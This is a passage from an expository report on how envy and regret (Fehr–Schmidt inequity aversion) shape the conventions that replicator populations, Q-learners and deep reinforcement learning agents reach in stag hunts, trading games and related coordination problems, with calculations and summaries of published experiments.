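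Long waits are a problem here too. With 100 men and 100 women, 25 women have to propose joint ownership at about the same time before men start to abandon the convention that women own everything. The unequal conventions that Cochran and O'Connor found could therefore last for a very long time, even if mistakes would eventually lead to equal ones.

People's ideas of fairness may also come from the conventions they already follow. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000), a study of farming in Illinois, argues that a customary contract perpetuates itself by creating expectations about what is fair. Someone used to an unequal contract may then feel no envy until the other side asks for more than custom allows. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't represent this, because it measures unfairness relative to equality rather than custom.

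## Where do learning agents depart from the replicator model?

Some learning agents follow the replicator equation almost exactly. Others start from the same point but end up at a different convention, usually because they explore. Still others remember earlier rounds and so reach patterns that the equation can't represent, such as taking turns. The numbers below for the stag hunt and the trading villages are new calculations unless a source is named.

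### A learning rule that matches the replicator equation

Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a version of a rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed in the 1950s. In a simple form of the rule, a hunter hunts stag with probability x, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After hunting stag and getting a payoff u, the hunter raises x by ku(1 − x), where k is a small step size. After hunting hare and getting u, the hunter lowers x by kux.

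For example, a hunter with α = 1, β = 0.25 and k = 0.1 might hunt stag 70% of the time (x = 0.7). Utilities in this game run from −3 to 5, so adding 3 and dividing by 8 rescales them to the required range of 0 to 1. A successful stag hunt is then worth 1 and raises x to 0.73. Catching a hare when the partner also hunts hare is worth 0.5 and lowers x to 0.665.

Since the hunter chooses stag with probability x and hare with probability 1 − x, the average change in x is

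x · k(1 − x)f_stag − (1 − x) · kx f_hare = kx(1 − x)(f_stag − f_hare)

This is the replicator equation multiplied by k. Chance largely determines any single step, but its effects average out over many small steps, and Borgers and Sarin prove that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. The earlier conclusions about envy, regret and the threshold x* therefore apply to these learners too.

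Learning agents follow the replicator model less closely when their learning steps aren't tiny. Any payoff above zero reinforces the action that produced it, so a lucky run can lock a hunter into the worse action. Ianni (2011) points out that agents using this kind of rule may fail to learn even a strict equilibrium.

### Adding exploration

A Q-learning agent moves its estimate Q of an action's value part of the way towards each new reward. Many such agents choose between actions with the softmax rule, under which the probability of hunting stag is

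x = exp(Q_stag/τ) / [exp(Q_stag/τ) + exp(Q_hare/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how much an agent explores. When τ is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate, and when τ is very high, it chooses almost at random.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the equation for x. Rearranging the softmax rule gives

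ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q_stag − Q_hare)/τ

Write Δ(x) for f_stag − f_hare, the true advantage of stag. As the agent learns, the gap between its two estimates moves towards Δ(x), at a speed proportional to the remaining error. The left-hand side changes at the rate (dx/dt)/[x(1 − x)], so

dx/dt ∝ x(1 − x)[Δ(x)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))]

The first term in the square brackets gives the replicator equation. The second comes from exploration and pushes x towards one half, more strongly the further away x is.

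This derivation assumes that agents update both estimates at the same rate. An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rare actions can stay out of date for a long time. Kianercy and Galstyan note that the equation holds again if rare actions get proportionally larger updates.

### Slow cooling selects the risk-dominant convention

For hunters with α = 1 and β = 0.25, Δ(x) is 6.75x − 4. The population stops changing at the shares of stag hunters for which the expression in square brackets is zero.

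| Temperature τ | Stable shares of stag hunters | Boundary between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | none |
| 3 | 39% | none |
| 2 | 22% | none |
| 1 | 2% and 85% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% and 99.6% | 63% |
| Close to 0 | 0% and 100% | 59% |

At high temperatures, only one share of stag hunters is stable, and it is slightly below half because hare does better against a half-and-half population. As the temperature τ falls, more people hunt hare, which makes hare an even better choice. A second stable state, in which most people hunt stag, appears when τ falls below about 1.01. By then only about 2% of the population still hunts stag, so slow cooling leads to everyone hunting hare from any start.

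Suppose 70% of the population hunts stag at first. Under the replicator equation, everyone ends up hunting stag, since 70% is above the threshold of 59%. If the population instead consists of Q-learners who start at τ = 3 and cool slowly, the share hunting stag first drops to 39%, and eventually everyone hunts hare.

This happens only if the cooling is slow. If the temperature dropped to 0.5 straight away, 70% would be above the boundary and the learners would settle on stag. They would also settle on stag if τ stayed below about 0.86 throughout. But even an established population of stag hunters switches to hare if τ rises above 1.01 for long enough, and it doesn't switch back when τ falls again.

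Slow cooling can also lead to the risky convention. Selfish hunters have a threshold of one third, so by the same argument they end up at all-stag even if only 20% hunt stag at first, whereas the replicator equation would take them from that start to all-hare. The starting point stops mattering for slowly cooled learners, and the outcome depends on whether α − β is above or below 1/3. Rare mistakes select the same convention, but take far longer in a large population.

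Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that in a symmetric game where stag's threshold is above one half, no symmetric rest point lies between one half and the threshold at any temperature. The stable share that starts near one half can therefore never join the one near all-stag.

They also simulated two agents in a stag hunt with R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1.5, where hare is risk-dominant. One exploration schedule started high and fell steadily to zero, and another started low, rose to a peak and then fell to zero. With enough exploration, both agents ended up choosing only hare from any starting point, even if only one of them explored that much.

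Cooling is less decisive when the two sides prefer different conventions. Leonardos and Piliouras found that the outcome of one such game depended on when and how much each agent explored. In the trading villages, neither market is risk-dominant if both villages have the same preferences. Kianercy and Galstyan show that in a game with no risk-dominant convention, the single rest point splits smoothly into two as the temperature falls, so a slight difference between the villages could determine where they trade.

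Many reinforcement learners instead explore by acting completely at random with a probability that falls over time. If that probability starts at one, they too first learn to prefer the risk-dominant action, because it does best against a partner who plays each action half the time. Similarly, according to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), perturbed learning automata, simple reinforcement learners that occasionally act at random, may all end up playing hare in a stag hunt where hare is risk-dominant.

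Other algorithms are harder to predict. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tested several in a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, where neither convention is risk-dominant. Two replicator learners would reach all-stag from half of all starting points. Three of the algorithms reached all-stag in all 30 runs, and the others didn't reach it consistently.

### Does the learning rule matter with only two actions?

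Golman and Page (2009), in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, state that how agents learn has no effect in a two-by-two game, which seems to contradict the cooling result. They compare the replicator equation with best-response learning, in which a small part of the population at a time switches to whichever action currently has the higher payoff. That action also spreads under the replicator equation, so the boundary is x* under both rules.

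Learning agents depart from the replicator model because they explore. Golman and Page mention learning rules with errors, such as the logit rule, but leave them out to keep the analysis simple. With exploration, stag hunting can decline even when it has the higher payoff. At τ = 3 and 70% stag hunters, the payoff to stag exceeds the payoff to hare by Δ = 0.725, but the resulting pull towards stag, Δ/τ, is only 0.24, which is weaker than the push of 0.85 towards one half.

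Their claim also depends on having a single population. Suppose selfish hunters come from two villages, as before, and only 10% of one village hunts stag at first. Under the replicator equation, just under 65% of the other village has to start out hunting stag for everyone in both villages to end up doing so. Under best-response learning, 45% is enough, because the first village switches to stag faster when its members don't need stag hunters to copy.

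With more than two actions, the learning rule can affect the outcome even in a single population without exploration. Golman and Page give an example with two kinds of stag and one hare. A hare is always worth 3, and each kind of stag is worth 1 plus 5 times the share of people hunting it. Suppose 38% hunt the first stag, 30% the second and 32% hare. The first stag is worth 2.9, the second 2.5 and hare 3, so best-response learners all switch to hare. But the average payoff is 2.81, so under the replicator equation the first stag also gains hunters, mostly at the expense of the second. Its share soon passes 40%, which makes it worth more than hare, and it eventually takes over.

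In this class of games, the replicator population provably reaches a cooperative convention whenever best-response learners do, and sometimes when they don't. When the game also includes some cooperative actions that a predatory action can exploit, the replicator population always finds an efficient convention as the stakes grow without limit, while best-response learners never do. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* builds on these comparisons and shows that, in some coordination games, letting agents occasionally use a second learning rule can change which equilibrium the population reaches. So a mixture of learners may not do what most of its members would do on their own.

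### Exploring more when payoffs are low

Softmax learners explore just as much at a good convention as at a bad one if the payoff gap between the two actions is the same. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who explore less when they are doing well, and this changes which convention they reach.

Each player holds a belief about how the others behave and plays a slightly noisy best response to it. After a long stretch of play, the player may test the belief against what they have observed. If it fails, they draw a new one at random. If it passes, they still draw a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is between 0 and 1, V is the value the player expects from the game, and f is an increasing function. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, a stag hunter who expects 5 replaces a belief that passed the test with probability 0.00001, while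 a hare hunter who expects 1 does so with probability 0.1.

Wang and Wu prove that as exploration and testing errors become very rare, players with the same f spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible. This happens because the worst-off player is the most likely to abandon the current outcome. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) has the corresponding result for games without changing states.

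In the stag hunt, this rule selects all-stag for any α and β, because a payoff of 5 each is better than 1 each. Envy makes hunting stag alone worse, which matters for softmax learners, but this rule selects based on what people get once they have coordinated.

Envy matters when the convention itself is unequal. With H = 4 and L = 2, the visitor to a village market is the worse-off trader and gets 2, so selfish traders move to the crossroads only if it gives them more than 2. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, inequity aversion lowers the visitor's utility to 1, so traders move to any crossroads that gives them more than 1.

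If only the southerners have these preferences and there is no crossroads, the two villages trade in the south. The worse-off trader there is a northerner with 2, while at the northern market it is a southerner with 1. The envious southerners get the market they prefer because they explore more when they do badly. More generally, Wang and Wu find that a function f that makes one player explore more can steer selection towards equilibria that favour that player.

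The result describes the very long run, so long waits may be a problem here as well. It also leaves out anyone else affected by the players' choices. When Wang and Wu apply it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, patient firms that remember enough and observe each other accurately enough always end up colluding. If the firms are identical, their profits can get arbitrarily close to a monopoly's, at their customers' expense.

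### Taking turns

Wang and Wu also show that when players remember more past rounds, the payoff of the worst-off player stays the same or rises. Memory helps because it allows new conventions. For example, traders who remember where they last met can alternate between the two markets. With H = 4 and L = 2, each then earns 3 on average, while a trader who is always the visitor earns 2.

Whether taking turns removes envy depends on when people compare their payoffs. If they compare over time, both have earned the same, so neither envies the other and each has an average utility of 3. If they compare after every encounter, one is always ahead. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the host's utility is 3.5 and the visitor's is 1, an average of 2.25. In general, comparing after every encounter lowers the average utility of taking turns by (α + β)(H − L)/2.

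Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't specify the period over which people compare payoffs, or whom they compare themselves with. The period makes no difference in a one-shot experiment, but the designer of a learning agent has to choose one.

Turn-taking can also make trade worthwhile between villages whose traders would otherwise stay at home. In the earlier example with H = 4 and L = 1, an envious visitor had a utility of −0.5 and a host 3.25. A trader who expects to host next time is better off making the trip if they value the next round at more than about 15% of the current one. This holds even if traders compare payoffs within each encounter. If they compared payoffs over time, the trips would cause no envy.

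The period over which inequity is measured also matters in the stag hunt. If a hunter judges each action by the utility that follows immediately but measures envy and regret on a long-run average, the penalty is almost the same whichever action the hunter has just taken, so it hardly affects which action looks better. Hunters with α = 1 and β = 0.25 would then learn much as selfish ones do, and slow cooling would lead them to stag instead of hare.

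*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) comes closest to testing this. Two agents choose between a high and a low reward, and both get nothing if they go for the same one. In one version they commit in advance, and in the other they can change direction on the way. They can coordinate by having one agent always take the high reward or by taking turns.

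The agents are independent Q-learners who know the outcome of the previous round. Their rewards include envy and regret, but the payoff gap is the difference between the sums of each agent's last two rewards, so two agents who alternate perfectly have no gap. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla use "loss aversion" for what this report calls envy, with β set to zero in the purest case.

In the simulations, 100 pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds each. Fairness was the number of high rewards won by the less successful agent divided by the number won by the other. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 moved fairness towards 1 in both versions, and in many combinations of α and β, turn-taking was the only outcome. Some pairs were still colliding when their runs ended, possibly because the runs were too short.

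Without envy, agents who committed in advance learned to take turns every time only if they were very patient, learned slowly and had more than 100,000 rounds. People needed about 25 rounds in the experiment that the simulation imitates. When the agents could instead change direction, those without envy learned to keep switching back and forth without reaching either reward.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla write that using the last two rewards was important for their results. With H = 4 and L = 2, an agent who always gets the low reward is 4 behind over two rewards, so at α = 0.5 its utility is zero, no better than colliding. With a per-encounter comparison, α would have to be 1 for its utility to fall to zero. The experiment is good evidence that envy can speed up turn-taking when agents compare rewards over time, but it doesn't show that a per-encounter comparison would have the same effect.

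Stable conventions may also require some agents to insist on their own interest. In *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, Sugawara (2011) had reinforcement learners repeat a conflict until they resolved it. Selfish agents with a clear ranking of outcomes formed stable and efficient societies, while indecisive agents who tolerated bad results made societies unstable.

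### Fair outcomes without envy

Learners can also reach cooperative or equal outcomes when α and β are both zero. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) criticises imitation as a model of people and contrasts it with reinforcement learning. It cites experiments in which imitation could account for about 62% of choices, and others in which people often responded to what others did, not to what others earned. This is also a problem for models of envy, since people can't envy earnings they don't know about.

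In one study in the review, two Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.2, T = 1.2 and P = 0. In the replicator model, cooperation can last in this game only if β is above about 0.14. The Q-learners cooperated without regret if they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. They learned to repeat an action that had gone well and to change one that had gone badly. If they were quick to forget or too short-sighted, cooperation fell to a low level or disappeared.

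Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Decoding fairness*, 2024) found something similar in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of a sum and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers could offer 30%, 50% or 80%, and responders could set any of these as their minimum. In a single round, a selfish responder should accept 30%, while a Fehr–Schmidt responder with α above 0.75 would refuse it.

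Two Q-learners alternated between proposer and responder and remembered the previous offer and minimum acceptable offer. When they learned slowly and gave weight to future rewards, they mostly proposed and demanded equal splits, even though their rewards contained no penalty for inequality. A responder that refuses a low offer earns less now but may teach the proposer to offer more. If the proposer doesn't raise its offers, the responder goes back to accepting low ones, so equal splits and low offers can both be stable.

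Equal splits also became less common as the low offer rose. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, nearly all offers were equal when the low offer was 10%, about 80% were equal when it was 25%, and only about half were equal when it was 45%. The researchers conclude that learning is enough to explain fairness. That is probably too strong, because their agents had 100 million rounds to learn before the researchers measured anything, and people reject unfair offers in experiments with far fewer rounds. People may bring habits they learned elsewhere to these experiments, but the model doesn't test this.

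### Do people learn conventions like this?

*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022) compares Q-learners with people. Groups of three played a volunteer's dilemma for 48 to 56 rounds. If at least one member volunteered, everyone received 80 points, but volunteering cost 50. In some groups, one member could volunteer for only 10. People tended to take turns when costs were equal, but when one member had a lower cost, that person usually did all the volunteering.

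The study simulated three types of learner. One chose whether to volunteer based on its own last two actions, another planned its next three actions at once, and the third planned only when to volunteer next. The study ran 58,080 simulations of 150 rounds each, covering many parameter settings. The table shows the error of the best version of each type in matching how often each pattern appeared among people.

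| Type of learner | Equal costs | One member with a lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back at its last two actions | 26.4 | 3.9 |
| Plans its next three actions | 6.8 | 25.0 |
| Plans when to volunteer next | 5.1 | 13.5 |

No single learner matched people in both games, and the best compromise had an error of 16.5 across the two. The learners that planned ahead took turns when costs were equal, but they sometimes needed 100 rounds to settle, longer than people took. All three types matched people better when they gave less weight to future rewards, whereas the ultimatum game learners needed to give them more weight to reach equal splits.

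Inequity aversion would predict the same two conventions. When costs are equal, a member who always volunteers gets 30 while the others get 80, and has a utility of 30 − 50α. This is negative if α is above 0.6, so a member that envious would rather nobody volunteered. A member with the lower cost who always volunteers gets 70 while the others get 80, and has a positive utility as long as α is below 7.

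In the unequal game, however, efficiency and inequity aversion predict the same convention, because the group earns most when the member with the lower cost always volunteers. When costs are equal, the group earns the same total whether one person always volunteers or everyone takes turns, so efficiency can't explain why people took turns. Envy could explain it, but so could simple learning, since the learners who planned ahead took turns without envy.

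## What happened when deep reinforcement learning agents were made inequity-averse?

Deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to choose their actions, cooperated more in some social dilemmas when their designers gave them envy or regret. It is much less clear which convention envy or regret would lead them to, because hardly anyone has tested either in a coordination game. The comparisons with the replicator model below, and other figures with no named source, are new calculations.

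Researchers built inequity-averse learners before deep reinforcement learning existed. In 2002, Katja Verbeeck, Ann Nowé and Johan Parent shared out work among computers using agents modelled on *Homo egualis*, the inequity-averse type mentioned earlier.

### Envy and regret in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues extended the Fehr–Schmidt formula to games in which agents move around a grid and collect rewards at different times. If agents compared only their latest rewards, one that had just eaten its first apple would seem to be ahead of one that had eaten ten a moment earlier. Each agent therefore has a smoothed reward e, which is updated at every step t:

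eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here r is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for about a third of an apple. The agent learns from its own reward minus the usual α and β penalties, which depend on the gaps between its smoothed reward and each other agent's. Agents can see each other's smoothed rewards at every step.

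The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values aren't comparable with those in a one-shot game, because an agent is penalized for the same lead at every step until it fades. For an agent that is level with the others and then eats an apple, the penalties add up to β/(1 − γλ), ignoring discounting and later apples. With β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.9, the total is 0.5. If γλ were above 0.95, the total would exceed the value of the apple. Fehr and Schmidt rule out a penalty that large for people.

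The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, they collect apples from a field, but apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
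| Regret | Large improvement, but most of the group must have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, a regretful agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. Two of the five agents in these groups consistently cleaned a lot. But selfish agents could exploit regretful ones, so regret worked only if it was common.

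In Harvest, envious agents fined those who took too much. With only two players, giving up reward to fine the other would be worthwhile for an agent with α = 5 as soon as the other was 0.2 apples ahead. One envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, although the fines destroyed a large amount of reward.

Hughes and colleagues argue that envy and regret helped because they penalised selfish behaviour soon after it happened. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples immediately, but the harm comes much later, so it is hard for the agent to learn that stripping the patch caused it. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared, which is good evidence that timing mattered in these games.

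They also give a simple model of the short run, in which a defector earns d and a cooperator earns less, c, whatever the others do. If a share x of the group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the group average by x(d − c) and has utility

d − βx(d − c)

Hughes and colleagues require only that β be positive, but the defector's utility falls below c only if βx is greater than 1. So β must be above 1, and cooperation sustains itself only when more than 1/β of the group cooperates. A β of 0.05 could have this effect only if its penalties built up over many steps. Regret would then turn the dilemma into a coordination problem with a threshold. This fits the researchers' explanation that regret worked better in Cleanup because agents there learned to cooperate early.

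These results don't directly show which convention a population would reach in a coordination game. Hughes and colleagues do count the stag hunt as a social dilemma, because their definition requires only that players have a reason to defect, either fear of being exploited or greed. Players in a stag hunt have only fear as a reason, while agents in Cleanup also have greed, because an agent does better by eating apples while others clean.

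Envy also helped in Harvest because agents could fine each other, which hunters in the stag hunt can't do. Hughes and colleagues write that envy's main effect is to lower a cooperator's payoff, as it does in the replicator model.

### Inequity aversion and guilt in a stag hunt

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a direct test. Two agents hunt on a 4 × 4 grid, starting either near the stag or near the hares. They get 4 each if they catch the stag together and 2 each if both catch hares. If only one catches a hare, that agent gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

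Selfish agents failed to learn to hunt stag from either start. Inequity-averse agents learned to do so from both, which is surprising given the replicator model. With these payoffs, the threshold is

x* = (2 + 3α)/(3 + 3α + 3β)

Selfish hunters do better hunting stag only when more than two thirds of the population hunts stag, so a population that starts with half its members doing so ends up all hunting hare, as the selfish agents did. For inequity aversion to reverse this, regret (β) would have to exceed envy (α) by more than 1/3. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the two-thirds threshold would rise to 94%.

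Strong regret is perhaps the simplest explanation for the inequity-averse agents' success. But the paper doesn't report the weights on envy and regret or vary them separately, so the result might also depend on how the agents explored the grid.

The paper is mainly about guilt, which here means letting another agent down. An agent is penalized if its partner gets less than the agent thinks the partner expected, and the penalty is θ times the shortfall. The agent estimates what the partner expected by tracking what the partner is likely to do and what the partner probably believes about the agent.

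Two hare hunters get 2 each, so neither feels regret in the Fehr–Schmidt sense. But if one thinks the other expected 3, guilt lowers its utility to 2 − θ. If it had hunted stag alone, it would have got 0 and its partner would have got the expected 3. The agent prefers this if θ is above 2, so all-hare is no longer an equilibrium. Guilt has no effect if the partner expected only 2, so it can't move agents away from the safe convention until they expect something better.

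Guilt-averse agents that started near the hares learned to hunt stag faster than inequity-averse ones. The guilt-averse agents also found out after each hunt whether their partner had cooperated, which may explain part of their advantage.

The researchers also tested guilt in a simple stag hunt with R = 40, S = 0, T = 30 and P = 20. Agents that updated their beliefs about their partner's expectations cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that didn't, especially when both were unlikely to hunt stag at first. However, the test used an extreme level of guilt aversion, θ = 200. At that value, an agent would rather hunt stag alone than hunt hare with a partner who expected a payoff just over 20.1.

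### Prosocial agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their theorem that prosociality enlarges the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium. In their simplest experiment, agents got 2 each if both hunted stag, a hare was always worth 1, and the payoff from hunting stag alone varied. Agents were either selfish or gave equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's.

Suppose hunting stag alone pays −1. The threshold is then two thirds for selfish agents and one third for prosocial ones. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 it would be 73%, so inequity aversion would make coordination on stag harder here. If all starting points are equally likely, the two-population replicator equation predicts that pairs reach all-stag this often:

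| Pair | Starting points that lead to all-stag |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | 26% |
| One selfish, one prosocial | 50% |
| Both prosocial | 74% |

In the experiment, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, whereas in the replicator model of this example, one helps exactly half as much as two. The difference may come from the learning rule or from the starting points, since the agents' random initial strategies may not have been spread evenly.

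Prosociality was less reliable in groups of five. When one agent was connected to all the others and they were connected only to it, making that agent prosocial greatly increased coordination on stag. A single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone was connected to everyone else.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determines how well a joint project does. Players coordinated poorly on high effort even when all five were prosocial and the project was very valuable. Extra effort improves the project only if everyone makes it, so one cautious player can hold back the group.

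Pairs of agents then learned on a 5 × 5 grid. In the grid version of the stag hunt, plants are worth 1 and catching the stag together is worth 5 to each agent, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses points. Making only one agent prosocial made little difference. The stag chases the nearest agent, so even a prosocial agent often meets it alone during early exploration and learns to avoid it. Making both agents prosocial worked better, because each then had a reason to keep its partner from facing the stag alone.

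A single prosocial agent did help in another game, also called Harvest, in which a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Agents that move at random often come across mature plants, so they easily discover that waiting for plants to mature earns more points. By contrast, in a version of the stag hunt where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt it because they almost never caught it by chance.

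A learning agent has to discover how to hunt stag, and changing its preferences may not help if it almost never experiences a successful hunt. The replicator equation can't represent this difficulty because it tracks only whether the number of competent stag hunters grows once some exist.

### Conventions among agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied a larger coordination problem in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. "Model-free" agents learn from experience without using a model of their world to plan ahead. Twenty-four of these agents lived in a field with 685 berry plants of five colours. An agent received a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

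Berries of a given colour ripen faster when there are more plants of that colour, so every agent benefits if the whole field is a single colour, but agents prefer different colours. Agents can replant unripe berries in any colour, although this takes time they could spend eating. They can also temporarily remove each other from the game.

With four groups of six, each preferring a different colour, the agents kept replanting each other's berries and no colour spread much. When the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, the largest group's colour, red, spread. Each group planted its own colour at first, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to red.

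A simple matching game predicts much of this. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and get a reward only if both choose the same colour, with 2 for their favourite and 1 for any other. If there are four equal groups and everyone starts with their own favourite, keeping it gives an average reward of 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and switching to another group's colour gives 0.25, so nobody switches. With the unequal groups, red gives 0.46 to agents who favour another colour, while their own colour gives 0.33 in a group of four and 0.42 in the group of five. The replicator equation therefore leads everyone to red, provided a few agents in each group try it.

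The equation also predicts that the whole field would become red, but the agents stopped well short of this. Once about 58% of berries were the same colour, they had little reason to keep planting, even when all 24 agents had the same favourite colour. Each preferred to eat while others planted.

Brightness as well as payoffs affected which colour won. When Köster and colleagues made one colour brighter than the rest, it became the most common, although the four groups were equal in size. Conventions were more complete when agents couldn't remove each other from the game, so the ability to punish made coordination harder in this game, although it had helped envious agents in Harvest.

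None of these agents had envy or regret, but inequity could matter in this game because agents who prefer another colour get half as much from each red berry as agents who prefer red. If everyone eats one berry in an all-red field, an agent outside the red group gets 1 less than 11 of the 23 others, so its utility is 1 − 0.48α. If α is above about 2.1, this utility is negative, and the agent would prefer that nobody had any berries.

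### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

The agents described so far learned together. Companies might instead train agents separately, and agents that first meet after training may have learned different conventions.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues studied this in a 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, using a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players choose which concert to attend, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. Bach gives the higher total payoff and Stravinsky gives equal payoffs, so one can reasonably argue for either.

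The researchers trained agents to maximise a chosen measure of the players' joint welfare and to punish a partner who stopped cooperating. In one version, the measure was the total payoff. In the inequity-averse version, it was the total minus a penalty for the gap between the players' payoffs. Without smoothing, Bach scores 5 − 3b and Stravinsky scores 4, where b is the weight on the gap, so this version favours Stravinsky when b is above 1/3.

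| Agents | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each, trained separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both kinds of agent cooperated almost perfectly with their own kind but got nothing when paired with the other kind. Agents can have the same problem even without being given different goals. The draft also reports tests of LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. Pairs trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, while agents from separate training runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70. Some pairs had learned to meet at one concert, some at the other, and some to alternate.

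The replicator model would not predict lasting failure here, because it assumes that the two populations keep adapting to each other. With selfish players, the Nash product is 4 for both conventions, so neither is risk-dominant. With Fehr–Schmidt preferences, any envy or regret makes Stravinsky risk-dominant, and it is the only convention left if player 2's α is above 1/3. But agents that are trained separately and then fixed may have learned different conventions, and they cannot adapt to each other. Inequity aversion helps them coordinate only if both designers use it.

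In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) extended the work to a grid game in which agents collect coins. They gave a pair a score of 1 if it did as well as possible by either measure of welfare. When one agent maximised the total and the other was inequity-averse, the pair scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which goal.

They also designed agents that accept either measure and switch when they notice that their partner is using the other one. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a partner that accepts only one measure can exploit a flexible agent and always get its preferred outcome. The envious southern traders got their preferred market in much the same way, by refusing to travel.

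These experiments don't separate envy from regret. The published version penalises the gap between the players' payoffs by the same amount whoever is ahead. The draft's formula uses one weight when player 1 is ahead and another when player 2 is. Both penalties reduce a measure of joint welfare rather than either player's utility.

### Language models and recent tests

Agents based on language models can form conventions too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had such agents meet in pairs and choose a name from a list. Both were rewarded if their choices matched and penalised if they didn't. Populations settled on a shared name although each agent knew only about its own past encounters. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference for them,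 and a large enough committed minority could overturn an established name. Since both agents always got the same payoff, this game can't show how envy or regret affects the choice of convention.

More recent work with inequity-averse rewards still focuses on social dilemmas. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses the smoothed penalties of Hughes and colleagues for comparison in dilemmas where agents are in unequal positions. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also compares its method with inequity-averse agents in social dilemmas.

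Other recent studies use a stag hunt but vary a preference other than inequity aversion. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, agents on a 9 × 9 grid hunted hare if they were risk-averse enough and stag otherwise. When their partners behaved erratically, the hare hunters kept most of their reward, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes agents that judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Most pairings ended with both agents hunting stag, but one ended with both hunting hare, and another kept mixing the two actions.

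A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that vary envy and regret separately in a coordination game, though some may exist. Such a test would be fairly simple. In the running example, a researcher could check whether agents that start by hunting stag half the time all end up hunting hare instead of stag once envy exceeds regret by more than 1/3.

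## Would envy and regret survive if preferences themselves evolved?

In the models so far, actions spread according to the utility they give. A stag hunter who comes home with nothing while their partner has a hare gets lower utility the more envious they are. But if an action spreads because the people who take it have more children, envy shouldn't matter, since the number of children someone can feed depends on how much meat they have, whatever they think of their partner's share. Preferences would then affect what people do, but only material payoffs would affect which preferences survive, and envy and regret might die out. The figures below are new calculations unless a source is named.

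### Satisfaction or material payoff?

One reply is that the earlier models describe imitation. People often know whether their neighbours are satisfied, and they are less likely to copy a stag hunter who resents a partner's hare. Ishii and Nishino likewise treated utility as fitness. Utility is also the right measure for reinforcement learners, because the reward they learn from includes the penalties for envy and regret.

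Material payoff is a better measure of success when children inherit their parents' behaviour, when firms close because they run out of money, or when people copy whoever looks rich. If hunters copied whoever had more meat, envy and regret would have no effect on the convention, and the threshold would be one third for everyone. Earnings are probably easier to see than contentment in many settings, so the earlier results may overstate the effect of envy where people learn mainly by watching others.

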